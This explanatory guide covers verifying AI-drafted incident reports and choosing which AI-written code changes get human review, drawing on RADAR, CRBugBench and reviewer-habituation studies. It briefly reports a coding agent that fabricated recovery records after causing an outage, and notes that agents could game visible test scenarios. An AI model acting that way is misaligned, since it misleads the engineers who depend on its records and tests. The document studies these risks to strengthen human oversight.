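Wrong reports are likely to turn up together, because a tool retrieves reports that are similar and a model that misreads one kind of graph will misread it every time. If errors were spread evenly, the other four reports would usually outweigh a wrong one. None of these sources measures how often wrong reports turn up together in practice.

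Accurate old reports may also help less than hoped. When Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the five most similar past incidents, its answers about causes became only slightly closer in meaning to the true ones, though its proposed fixes improved more. Both results rely on automatic similarity scores, which have the weaknesses described above.

Some teams try to keep errors out of the archive. Palcuie's team tells Claude to insert a to-do note wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat a report as official until people have resolved every note. This catches only the doubts that the model flags, and the models in *CloudIR-Bench* rarely reported that they couldn't identify a cause. Google separates records verified by human experts from those labelled by software, and uses the verified ones to judge how far it can trust the rest. To collect verified records with little effort, it asks on-call engineers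 to accept, change or reject a suggested description of the fix as soon as they declare an incident under control. If an engineer accepts the suggestion without reading it, the software's guess is recorded as verified.

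## Checking a machine-written incident report

A wrong incident report does the least harm if a reviewer stops it before it reaches the archive, which means going back to the records and people behind the draft. The check runs in this order:

1. Responders note their own accounts before they read the draft.
2. The reviewer finds a log line, graph or message for every factual claim.
3. The reviewer tests the order of events.
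4. The reviewer asks what would have happened without the stated cause.
5. Someone interviews the people involved.
6. The team meets to discuss the points on which people disagree.
7. The team matches each follow-up task to a cause that the evidence supports.

Most of these steps adapt guidance for human-written reports. *Postmortem Culture* is a chapter of Google's workbook on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running. *Howie* (Maguire, Jones and Huerta Granda, 2021) is a guide to investigating incidents. Both draw on practitioners' experience rather than experiments. *Howie* recommends an investigator who knows the system but did not take part in the response and has no authority over the people who did.

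### A traffic spike that came too late

In an invented example, all the servers of a ticket-booking service share a pool of 200 database connections. Each request briefly uses one connection. If none is free, the request waits and eventually fails. At 14:02, a deployment (a release of new code or settings) cuts the pool to 20. Errors begin at 14:05. The booking app resends each failed request four minutes later, so at 14:09 traffic rises from 600 to 1,000 requests a second. An engineer adds servers at 14:20, which doesn't help, and reverses the deployment at 14:30. The errors stop a minute later.

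The AI tool's draft reads: "A spike in customer traffic overwhelmed the booking service. The on-call engineer added servers, and the service recovered at 14:31. The 14:02 deployment was unrelated. Follow-up: add more servers and improve monitoring."

### Notes before the draft

Each responder should spend five minutes writing down what they noticed first, what they thought was wrong, what they did and how sure they were. The engineer in the example might write: "Errors mentioned connections. Adding servers did nothing. Reversed the 14:02 release because it was the only recent change." The team can then see that this account conflicts with the draft before anyone opens a log.

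People should write these notes before reading the draft because it can change what they remember. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) found that witnesses formed more false memories after an interview with a generative chatbot than after one with a pre-scripted chatbot. Those interviews included misleading questions, so reading a wrong draft may have a smaller effect.

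It may also help engineers to note how sure they are of their own answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at cases in which 27 participants' first answers differed from an AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. The analysis was exploratory, and a confident engineer can still be wrong.

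Forming an opinion before seeing the machine's doesn't fully protect people from its influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made estimates alone and then again with AI advice. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's advice had a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Teams should therefore keep each responder's original notes unedited, so that others can see what the responder thought before reading the machine-written draft.

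### A source for every claim

The reviewer next splits the draft into separate claims and looks for a record of each. *Postmortem Process*, a guide for responders, asks for a link to the data behind every item in the timeline, and for the queries people used, so that others can repeat them. For the booking example, the result might look like this:

| Claim in the draft | What the records show | Result |
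|---|---|---|
| Customer traffic spiked | Requests rose at 14:09, and the extra ones repeat the IDs of failed requests | Traffic rose, but the app was resending requests |
| The spike overwhelmed the service | The first errors, at 14:05, read "no free connection" | Contradicted |
| Adding servers restored the service | New servers started at 14:20 and errors continued for 11 minutes | Contradicted |
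| The service recovered at 14:31 | The last error is at 14:31 | Supported |
| The 14:02 deployment was unrelated | The deployment cut the pool from 200 to 20 | Doubtful |
| *Missing from the draft* | An engineer reversed the deployment at 14:30 | Add to the report |

The last row comes from the engineer's note. Without the notes, a claim table can't show what the draft leaves out.

The records used to check a report must come from the original systems, because a summary by the tool that drafted the report can repeat the draft's errors. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1673*, a coding agent reportedly caused a 33-minute outage and then fabricated records of the recovery. A reviewer who relied on those records would have found apparent support for a false claim.

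Tools can make this step quicker. Google's alert system, for example, links every finding to its source data, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Microsoft (2026) also advises against asking a model to generate fields that have exactly one correct value in the input data. Ordinary software can copy a deployment time without risk of inventing it.

It's best to save the records early. In the abstract of her QCon San Francisco talk *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), Huerta Granda warns that models, prompts and permissions may change before an investigation is finished. If an AI agent was part of the system that failed, the team should record which version was running and what instructions it had.

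### Order first, then cause

Checking the order of events exposes the error in the booking draft. Errors began at 14:05 and traffic rose at 14:09, so the rise can't have started them. The reviewer needs only two graphs in the same time zone to see this. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*, an engineer at Honeycomb, a monitoring company, says that "new traffic patterns can show up as red herrings when debugging".

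The timeline has to start early enough to include what changed before the first error. *Learning Inside the Box* (Silber, 2025) points out that where to start is a choice. If the booking timeline began with the first error, it would leave out the deployment. It is safer to start at the last time everything was normal and list every change since then.

But an earlier event isn't necessarily a cause, so the reviewer must also ask whether the failure would have happened without it. Suppose that each request uses a connection for 0.1 seconds. The average number in use is the number of requests per second multiplied by that time:

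600 × 0.1 = 60 connections in normal traffic;

1,000 × 0.1 = 100 connections with the resent requests.

The old pool of 200 connections could have handled the extra traffic. The new pool of 20 could serve only 20 / 0.1 = 200 requests a second, a third of normal traffic, so the service would have failed even without the extra traffic. This calculation assumes that requests don't hold connections for longer when the database is busy. The reviewer could check this by looking for a day when the old pool handled 1,000 requests a second. The service's quick recovery after the engineer reversed the deployment also suggests that the smaller pool caused the failure.

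Sometimes a failure needs two causes. In Silber's example, a flash sale brings a burst of traffic to an online shop while planned maintenance has reduced its capacity. If the shop could have coped with either one alone, the report should list both as causes.

A protocol in *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) helps with such cases by separating the *trigger* that started a failure, the *amplifier* that spread it and the *concealer* that hid it, and by requiring investigators to explain why the failure happened when it did and not earlier. In the booking example, the smaller pool was the trigger and the resent requests were an amplifier. The traffic graph therefore belongs in the report, but in a different role than in the draft. The concealer might be an alert that covered the servers' workload but not the number of free connections.

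This step is mostly compatible with *Howie*, even though *Howie* has the facilitator open the review meeting by promising to avoid counterfactuals. That promise is one of the ground rules about blame, and it makes sense for remarks such as "she should have checked the pool size", which judge a person with hindsight. Whether 200 connections would have been enough is a question about the system, and the reviewer can settle it before the meeting.

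### Log-Insight's evidence lists

Finding sources takes time, and some tools now supply them with the diagnosis. Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Log-Insight*, describe a system that Huawei uses to investigate incidents. Half an hour of logs there can exceed two million lines, so conventional software first sorts the lines into errors and successes and looks for values that are unusually common among the errors. It flags a value *v* if

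P(*v* | error) > 0.01 and P(*v* | error) / (P(*v* | success) + ε) > 3,

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In other words, the value must appear in more than 1% of errors and be over three times as common there as among successes. A language model then uses the flagged values and a summary of the logs to write a ranked list of possible causes.

Each report includes the exact log patterns and percentages behind every hypothesis. One entry gives a server address that appeared in 15.3% of error logs and 0.0% of success logs. The software copies these figures directly into the report, so the model can't misquote them there. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues say an engineer can check the numbers against the log database in under 30 seconds, though they report no timings. Huawei's engineers consistently named this transparency as the main reason they adopted the tool.

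In a test, Log-Insight ran ten times on each of 11 past incidents. A run scored 1 if the true cause came first in its list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if the cause was missing. The average score was 0.79. The true cause was among the top three in over 90% of runs and missing from 4 of the 110. A run took 27 seconds on average. On three of the incidents, the average score was 0.84, compared with 0.45 when the model received a random selection of log lines instead.

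These results are promising but come from one company and few incidents. A second language model scored the runs, although a human expert who checked a fifth of them agreed with it over 90% of the time. More importantly for reviewers, the researchers didn't measure whether the supporting evidence was accurate, or whether it helped engineers reject wrong hypotheses.

In two of the four runs that missed the cause, the software had found the right signal, but the model gave more weight to another explanation. An engineer should therefore read the percentages before the model's account of them.

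Correct percentages can't establish what caused a failure. In the booking example, every request from 14:05 onwards uses the pool of 20, whether it succeeds or fails. If the logs record the pool's size, the value 20 appears in 100% of both groups, so the ratio is about 1 and the software doesn't flag it. If the analysis starts at 13:45, the pool size could stand out, but so could the resent requests, which appear only after things went wrong. The engineer has to check the order of events and ask what would have happened without each one. Log-Insight looks for errors, so its developers warn that incidents in which a service only slows down may need a different method.

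### Interviews and the meeting

The logs show that the pool shrank but not why someone shrank it. Maguire and colleagues suggest interviewing the person who wrote the change, the person who requested it and anyone who might feel blamed, for 20 to 60 minutes each. The interviewee should do about five times as much talking as the interviewer. In the booking example, the author of the change might explain that the new limit was meant for a test system, but that the test and live systems read the same settings file, which the team needs to know to prevent a repeat.

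Guides differ on how much interviewers should know beforehand. Maguire and colleagues want them to study the chat and prepare questions. Te Tāhū Hauora Health Quality & Safety Commission's *Guide to doing a learning review* (2023), written for New Zealand's health services, recommends that they know as little as possible about the harm, so that they don't collect evidence for a theory they already hold. A reasonable compromise is to read the chat but not the AI's draft. The New Zealand guide also recommends asking "what" and "how" instead of "why". "How did you choose 20?" invites a description, while "Why did you cut the pool?" can sound like an accusation.

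Maguire and colleagues write that differences between people's accounts often lead to the most productive review meetings. They advise sending participants the interim findings in advance with specific questions, such as whether a technical detail is correct, because people may otherwise only glance at the document. The meeting should cover two to five topics.

In the booking example, a marketing manager may still believe that a promotional email caused the traffic, while the engineer thinks the app was resending requests. The meeting should start with that disagreement. If the facilitator reads the draft aloud instead, everyone hears the same account and the meeting may end without either person speaking. If nobody disagrees with the draft, the facilitator can ask someone whose original note differed from it to describe what they saw.

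### Tasks that match a cause

If the team had accepted the booking draft, it would have bought more servers, all of which would have waited for the same 20 connections. The other task, "improve monitoring", has no defined end. Google criticises words like "improve" for this reason and recommends giving each task an owner, a priority and a verifiable end state.

| Supported cause | Follow-up task |
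|---|---|
| A test setting reached the live system | Keep the two systems' settings in separate files |
| The deployment tool accepted a 90% cut | Block any cut of more than half without the database owner's approval |
| No alert covered the pool | Send an alert when fewer than 10% of connections are free for a minute |
| The app resent every failed request | Limit how many requests the app can resend at once |

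A task that fits none of the supported causes should come off the list, even if it sounds sensible.

Follow-up tasks that address an incident's cause can limit the damage from later incidents, as they did at Google. Its engineers once repeated a command to retire a group of machines. By then the list of machines was empty, and the software treated an empty list as "no filter", so it erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. The team spent weeks adding checks to its automation. Google reports that these checks greatly reduced the extent of a similar incident three years later.

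The team should check that each task matches a cause before any tool files it. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which the AI tool drafts the report, suggests tasks, enters them in the tracking system and assigns them to engineers. This saves typing, but a task with a number and an owner already looks approved. A team using such a tool can have it hold the tasks until someone has checked the cause.

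Google considers a report without tasks ineffective, but the co-founder of incident.io told The Pragmatic Engineer that reviews work better when teams don't feel that every review must produce tasks. Honeycomb stopped tracking these tasks because most were things its engineers would have done anyway. When a model writes the first draft, not requiring tasks seems safer, since the model can always produce a plausible one. Maguire and colleagues suggest giving people a short time after the meeting to think about which repairs are worth doing.

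### Writing the report or editing the draft

A person can write the report from evidence that a machine gathered, or edit a machine's draft. Even Hochstein accepts a machine's help with gathering evidence. Google's tools have long done this, filling in the timeline, chat logs and severity so that writers can concentrate on causes and repairs.

Having a person write the report takes longer. Google's example of a bad report came out four months after the outage, when people would have forgotten important details. A human writer can also be wrong or leave out their own mistakes, so someone else still has to check the report.

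Editing a machine-written report is quicker than writing one, but the editor starts with the cause given in the draft and may correct only the sentences around it. The editor may also remember less of the incident. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) cites the *generation effect*, the finding that people usually recognise material they produced themselves better than material they only read.

The share of time saved by editing a machine-written draft depends on the rest of the investigation. By Strutsovski's figures, a report takes up to two hours by hand and 20 minutes with a draft. Suppose a serious incident also requires four half-hour interviews, each with two people present, and a one-hour meeting of eight. These take 12 hours of people's time, so a draft would cut the total from 14 hours to about 12.3, or by 12%. For a minor incident with no interviews or meeting, a draft would cut the total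 from two hours to 20 minutes, or by 83%. Editing therefore saves the largest share of the work on minor incidents, from which the team usually has least to learn.

Maguire and colleagues list signs besides severity that an incident deserves a thorough investigation, including the involvement of more than two teams, confusion among the responders, an apparent repeat of an earlier incident and a near miss that could have been much worse. A person should write the report in those cases, but an edited draft is suitable for a brief, familiar failure with a clear cause. The booking outage might have seemed suitable for an edited draft at first, since it lasted 26 minutes. Once the claim table contradicts the stated cause, though, someone should rewrite the report from the evidence, because the draft's summary and tasks both follow from the wrong cause and an editor could easily miss one of them.

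### Signs that nobody checked

John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy who now advises companies on incidents, told The Pragmatic Engineer that most reports are "written to be filed, not to be read or learned from". He said this before AI drafting, which makes such reports less work to produce. Four signs should make a reader suspicious of a report.

**No edits** means the approved text is identical to the machine's draft. A short report on a simple incident may need no changes. If there are edits, it's worth checking whether they changed a time, a cause or a task.

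It is a warning sign if nobody questioned the draft and it mentions no theory that the responders tried and rejected. Real investigations usually include wrong guesses, such as the one that led the booking engineer to add servers.

**No named source.** The report attributes its findings to "analysis" or "logs" without identifying a particular graph, query or person.

A reader can test whether the tasks in a report are specific to the outage by replacing the name of the service with another one. "Add more servers and improve monitoring" would make as much sense for a payment system as for a website.

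The booking draft has all four. None of them proves the report is wrong, and a tool can easily add links and specific-sounding tasks to a report that nobody has checked. A reader with only five minutes should open the evidence for the stated cause and compare its time with the time of the first error.

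## Deciding which changes need a human reviewer

Reading the 620-line payment refactor properly would take about three hours, and few teams can spend that long on every pull request. A team can have a person review everything and accept the delay, exempt the changes least likely to do harm, or stop reading code altogether.

Many developers expect people to keep reviewing code. Of the 100 developers at five companies who took part in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, 47% expected to spend more time on review over the following five years, and 23% expected to spend less. Many thought AI would check a change first and a person would check it afterwards. Some said a company needs a person who is legally responsible for the code. One developer doubted that AI could both write and review code, since "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it".

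*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) argues for *risk tiering*, which means sorting changes by likely harm so that only some need a human reviewer. If people must read every line, a team can't ship faster than they read. But if one model approves another's code, it's unclear what independent evidence there is that the code works. Bhati would therefore ask for more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. A dangerous change might need tests written by a person, approval from the code's owner and a trial release to a few users, while a correction to the documentation needs much less.

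One team at StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to companies' systems, has dropped human review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's rule as "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

Meta applies risk tiering on a large scale with a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues describe. A diff (pull request) must pass several stages to merge without a human reviewer. If it fails any of them, a person reviews it.

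RADAR first sorts diffs by author. Some come from programs that apply one fixed transformation, such as reorganising the same kind of line in thousands of files. People vet the transformation once, and its diffs then skip the risk score and the AI review. Others come from AI tools, often an agent following a *runbook*, a stored prompt for one type of job, such as removing unused code. The rest come from people, who may have used AI.

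The next stage applies eligibility rules. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few diffs rejected by people or later undone, and had enough diffs merged to judge it by. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. It also excludes those with words such as "test" in their names, so that AI doesn't alter tests unsupervised. A human author needs a suitable role and a place on an on-call rota. A person must review open-source code and code that falls under US financial reporting rules, whoever the author is.

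A machine-learning model then scores how likely the diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta sets the thresholds as percentiles, so at P20 only the 20% of diffs with the lowest scores pass.

| Source of the diff | Usual threshold |
|---|---|
| Person | P5 |
| AI tool or runbook without special approval | P20 |
| Approved runbook with a strong safety record | P50 |

Meta's rules are stricter for people than for AI, presumably because a runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, while a person's diffs can vary widely. Each part of the company can choose its own thresholds, and one has effectively switched off the score for automated diffs and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

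That reviewer is a language model that reads the code and checks each change against lists of safe and risky signs. To approve a diff, it must place every change in a safe category and report confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single risky sign, such as a suspected bug or security weakness, sends the diff to a person. The confidence score is the model's own rating, so an 8 doesn't mean a measured 80% chance of being right.

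The safe list includes refactors that don't change behaviour and "defensive programming additions". In the payment example, `retries=3` could easily pass for one of these.

Automated tests and other checks must also give acceptable results. Meta limits how many diffs each runbook can merge in a day, with limits ranging from 10 to 2,000, to reduce the damage a faulty runbook can do before somebody notices. Approved diffs from AI tools wait for a set time before merging, and a person can still reject them. For human authors, RADAR has two levels of approval. The first lets them merge immediately and get a review later, and the stricter one removes the review.

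### What the low incident rate means

RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 diffs and landed (merged) more than 331,000 of them. RADAR's diffs had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Meta relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50 and saw no worsening in safety. Median review time, including waiting, was 35% lower than with human reviewers.

These ratios don't show that machine review is better than human review, because RADAR handles diffs that Meta chose for their low risk. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of diffs would then cause the remaining 40%, and their incident rate relative to the flagged diffs would be

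(0.40 / 0.90) / (0.60 / 0.10) ≈ 0.07.

The unflagged diffs would cause incidents less than a tenth as often, even if every diff got the same review. RADAR selects more strictly than this and excludes sensitive code, so selection might explain the whole difference.

A low ratio could even hide harm. If the same low-risk diffs would have caused incidents at one hundredth the rate of other diffs with human reviewers, RADAR would have doubled the number of incidents among them and could still report a ratio of one fiftieth. The denominator may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because the rates cover all the diffs it reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't land.

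A footnote offers more relevant evidence. Experts examined the incidents, and the wording suggests they concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, but they were judging in hindsight.

A fair test would send a random half of the diffs that pass every stage to human reviewers as well, then compare outcomes between the two groups. It would have to be large because incidents are rare. If 1 in 10,000 of these diffs caused an incident with human review and 2 in 10,000 did without it, Meta would need roughly 235,000 diffs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reverts are probably more common, so they would be easier to study. Detecting a rise in the revert rate from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,800 diffs in each group, which is still too many for most companies.

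Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign diffs at random. Their results do support the more modest claim that Meta found a large class of changes that seldom cause trouble without human review. That may be enough for a team to exempt similar changes, provided its own tests and release process are as good as Meta's.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

RADAR depends partly on how well a model can judge code. Yang and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with a benchmark, CRBugBench. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and asked AI agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. They used 1,000 cases from 98 public projects and 800 from one large company's private code. An agent succeeded if the known bug was among its five most serious findings.

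The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in public projects. A review cost about three dollars and took ten minutes. The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only later. A model from five months earlier caught 47.7% overall, so today's models probably do better than any in the test. False alarms don't count against an agent unless they push the real bug out of its top five findings, so the scores don't measure how much reviewer time an agent would waste.

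The agents did worse on the private code, by up to 25.5%. In the public projects, a statistical model that adjusted for other features of each case linked several conditions to success or failure:

| Condition | Odds of finding the bug |
|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.6 times as high |
| The bug is severe | 1.9 times as high |
| The change mixes more kinds of file | 0.8 times as high |
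| The change is much larger than average | 0.6 times as high |
| The change fixes another bug instead of adding a feature | 0.5 times as high |
| The bug makes the software harder to use, not incorrect | 0.5 times as high |

An agent with a 72% chance of finding a bug in a new feature would have about a 57% chance in an otherwise similar bug fix. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. Agents also did worse on private code, partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects.

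Across the leading models, agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in 56.2%. They spent only about 8% of their steps running the code and most of the rest reading and searching.

AI reviewers sometimes relied too much on what the author said about the code. In a case from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. An agent that wrote "No change in behaviour" could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way, so a team might have the AI review the code before showing it the description.

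Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports merging without human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For anything else, they would use agents to find more bugs and leave the final decision to an accountable person.

### When the author and reviewer share a blind spot

A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses. Suppose that two AI reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. If their misses are unrelated, both miss

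0.30 × 0.30 = 9%.

But suppose that 20% of bugs depend on a fact that neither model knows, and each reviewer misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 30% overall, but both miss

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² ≈ 21%.

Because of this *correlated error*, the second reviewer catches less than a third of the bugs the first one missed, instead of more than two-thirds. However many similar reviewers are added, at least 20% of the bugs will still be missed. The same applies when AI both writes and reviews the code. If a model writes a bug because it hasn't learned a rule, another copy of the model won't have learned it either.

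Zietsman (2026) tested this in three small experiments that March. Each used five short Python functions with one bug planted in each, and AI tools reviewed every function five times without being told what it should do. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook errors, such as miscounting pages, and Claude caught all of them every time. In the second, each bug broke a convention from a particular industry. Claude always caught three of these and caught a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never caught the fifth, a method for estimating interest rates that differs from the one bond traders use. In all five reviews of that function, Claude criticized something else and said the calculation was correct.

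The third experiment compared four tools on new bugs of this kind:

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Check digits in ship numbers | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Electricity charges | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

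The fuel code swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and in all five reviews Claude confidently stated that the swapped values were the official rule. If the four tools' errors were unrelated, their separate miss rates imply that all four would miss the same bug about 2% of the time. All four missed the diagnosis bug, which is one bug in five.

With so few bugs, these figures only illustrate the problem. Zietsman also chose bugs to suit the hypothesis, so the experiments don't show how often a real AI author makes mistakes that an AI reviewer can't detect. The experiments included no human reviewers, and a programmer who had never worked in aviation would probably miss the fuel error too, so the gap in knowledge matters more than whether the reviewer is a person or a machine.

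Using a tool from another company can help, as Gemini did with the fuel reserves, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues compared three combined reviews from one model with three combined reviews from different models. The mixed set caught slightly fewer bugs. It caught 66.8% of those that people had caught before merging, compared with 68.0% for the single-model set, and 52.8% of those found later, compared with 53.6%.

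People add more variety. Half the public bugs in CRBugBench are ones that human reviewers caught, by design, and the best agent caught 71.9%. Unrelated misses would give a combined rate of

1 − (0.50 × 0.281) ≈ 86%.

The real figure was 82.1%, so people and the agent shared some blind spots but far from all. People were better at noticing hard-to-maintain code, and agents were better at finding severe bugs. Both figures leave out bugs nobody has found yet.

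Another remedy is to write the rule down as a test. Zietsman also ran tests that specified the required behaviour, such as how much fuel a jet must carry, and these caught every planted bug. The comparison favours the tests, because whoever wrote them knew which bugs to look for. Still, a test can check a rule that no model has learned, as long as somebody on the team knows the rule and thinks to include it.

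### Teams that don't read the code

StrongDM's team relies on this kind of check instead of reviewers. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) describes Dan Shapiro's scale of AI-assisted programming, which runs from "spicy autocomplete" to the "dark factory", named after factories that need no lights because nobody works in them. A developer in the middle of the scale becomes a full-time reviewer of AI-written code, while at the top nobody reviews the code.

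McCarthy writes that StrongDM's agents use specifications and scenarios to write code, test it and revise it until it works. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), the three engineers design the specifications, choose the test scenarios and watch the scores. They judge the software by its behavior and never look at how it works internally.

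In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, Willison (2026) calls the ban on review the most interesting of the team's rules and asks how it could be sensible when language models are so prone to "inhuman mistakes". Stanford Law School objects that the team is building security software, so a flaw could let an intruder into the systems of StrongDM's customers.

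Scenarios test only what someone thought to include. In the payment example, a scenario in which the provider takes the money but never replies would expose the double charge. Without that scenario, the code could get perfect scores and still charge twice. The scenarios also have to stay hidden from the agents that write the code, or an agent could write code that passes them without solving the problem.

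AI does most of Google DeepMind's coding, but the company reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published that month, finds that parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". According to 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on self-improving AI, AI completed 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes as of September, but only 11.9% of merge requests were "fully autonomous". A change counted as autonomous only if it needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

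The 88% figure therefore measures how much people direct the agents, not how much they review. Someone could give an agent ten instructions and merge the result unread, or give it one and check every line. The figure is evidence that agents still need help, but other companies can't use it to decide which changes are safe to merge without review.

Even if the scenarios are good enough to catch the bugs, nobody on the team learns how the code works. This comprehension debt becomes a problem during an outage, when the on-call engineers have to diagnose a system whose code no person has read. They can ask an AI, but they have little basis for judging its answer. The specifications describe what the system should do, which is less useful for working out why it is failing.

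Engineers already depend on compilers and libraries they have never read, but other people maintain those, and thousands of users report their faults. A company's own AI-written code may have no experts maintaining it, so the comparison may not justify a dark factory.

Risk tiering also causes some loss of shared knowledge, though the problem is milder. Adams and colleagues consider the loss acceptable at Meta for now because the diffs RADAR covers differ from the ones people usually review. They warn that this may change as RADAR covers more diffs.

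### A rule for a smaller team

Most teams don't have Meta's risk model and can't start from scratch like StrongDM. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) compares them to self-driving cars that must share the road with human drivers. Cate's audit of one open-source team helps show what people should stop checking. She had AI agents turn the team's past review comments into 57 checks and apply them to about 500 recent pull requests.

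The agents found around 700 problems, 71% of which no human or AI reviewer had mentioned. Reviewers had raised 75% of the problems that required judgement but only 10% of those that an ordinary automated check could find. The 75% is probably inflated, because the agents could see the old reviews. The missed problems seemed to do little damage. Later bug fixes touched 20 of the 345 that Cate could trace, against about 17 expected by chance, although she followed them for six weeks at most. A team loses little by leaving the automatable checks to software, which at least applies them consistently.

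For the rest, a team can write a short rule based on Meta's exclusions and the conditions in which AI reviewers fail. For example, a person must review a change if any of these is true:

- It affects money, permissions, personal data or the deletion of anything.
- It alters tests or automated checks.
- It fixes a bug in code that other parts of the system depend on.
- It depends on a business or legal rule that no test covers.
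- It mixes several kinds of change, and the author can't split it.

The payment refactor needs a reviewer under the first condition, whatever its description says. A spelling correction in a help page doesn't.

The team can test the rule on its own history by counting how many of the changes behind past incidents the rule would have exempted from human review. If it would have exempted none of the last 20, the true share of incident-causing changes it exempts could still be as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard.

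The rule may also save less time than it seems to. The team in the earlier example has time to read only about a third of its code properly. Low-risk changes are probably shorter than average, so exempting two-thirds of its pull requests would leave more than a third of the code to review. The team would still have to produce less code or spend more time on review.

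## Finding out whether reviewers still check

A rule that sends risky changes to a person helps only if that person reads them, and an approval alone doesn't show whether they did. A team can look for clues in its review history, which takes little effort, or run a test whose answer it already knows. Researchers who have studied the histories of many thousands of AI-authored pull requests disagree about whether oversight is weakening.

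### Approving more with practice

*Habituation* is a decline in one person's scrutiny as they repeatedly review similar items. Haoran Yu's team looked for it in *Habituation at the Gate*, using 11,429 reviews of AI-authored pull requests from the first seven months of 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests in popular public projects. The team put each person's reviews in order, split them into tenths and pooled each tenth across reviewers.

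| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews had comments but no verdict. At first, reviewers gave 2.5 approvals for every request for changes, and by the end they gave 7.6. They also wrote 22% fewer inline comments. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

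The median delay between when a pull request was opened and a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. This delay is mostly waiting time, so it is a poor measure of how much attention the reviewer gives the change. A reviewer with a backlog might reach a change after 13 hours and then spend either a minute or an hour on it.

Yu's team thinks habituation under a growing workload fits these figures best. The main alternative is that the agents' code got better, so reviewers had good reason to trust it more and object less.

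Review records can't separate the two explanations without a measure of code quality, which the study lacked. Suppose that 40% of an agent's changes are defective, and that a reviewer objects to 60% of the defective ones and 2% of the sound ones. The reviewer objects to

0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.02 ≈ 25% of changes.

If the agent improves until only 10% of its changes are defective, the same careful reviewer objects to 7.8% of all changes. If the agent stays the same but the reviewer's catch rate drops to 16%, the reviewer objects to 7.6%. The objection rates are almost identical, but out of 1,000 changes, the reviewer approves 40 defective ones in the first case and 336 in the second.

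Yu's team ruled out the possibility that reviewers had become more lenient overall. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. But improving agents would also produce this pattern, and all four main agents received updates that year.

The team found that the number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did, which suggests that better agents aren't the whole explanation. However, the date and a reviewer's experience always increase together, so it's hard to separate their effects. People also get better at using agents. A reviewer who has learned to write clearer instructions gets better code back and has a good reason to approve more of it.

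Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those with a stable rate commented about as much as before. The researchers consider this their best evidence for habituation, because they expect a reviewer with justified trust to keep inspecting just as closely. But a sound change needs few comments however closely someone reads it, so commenting would also fall if the trust were justified, and the study makes habituation plausible without establishing it.

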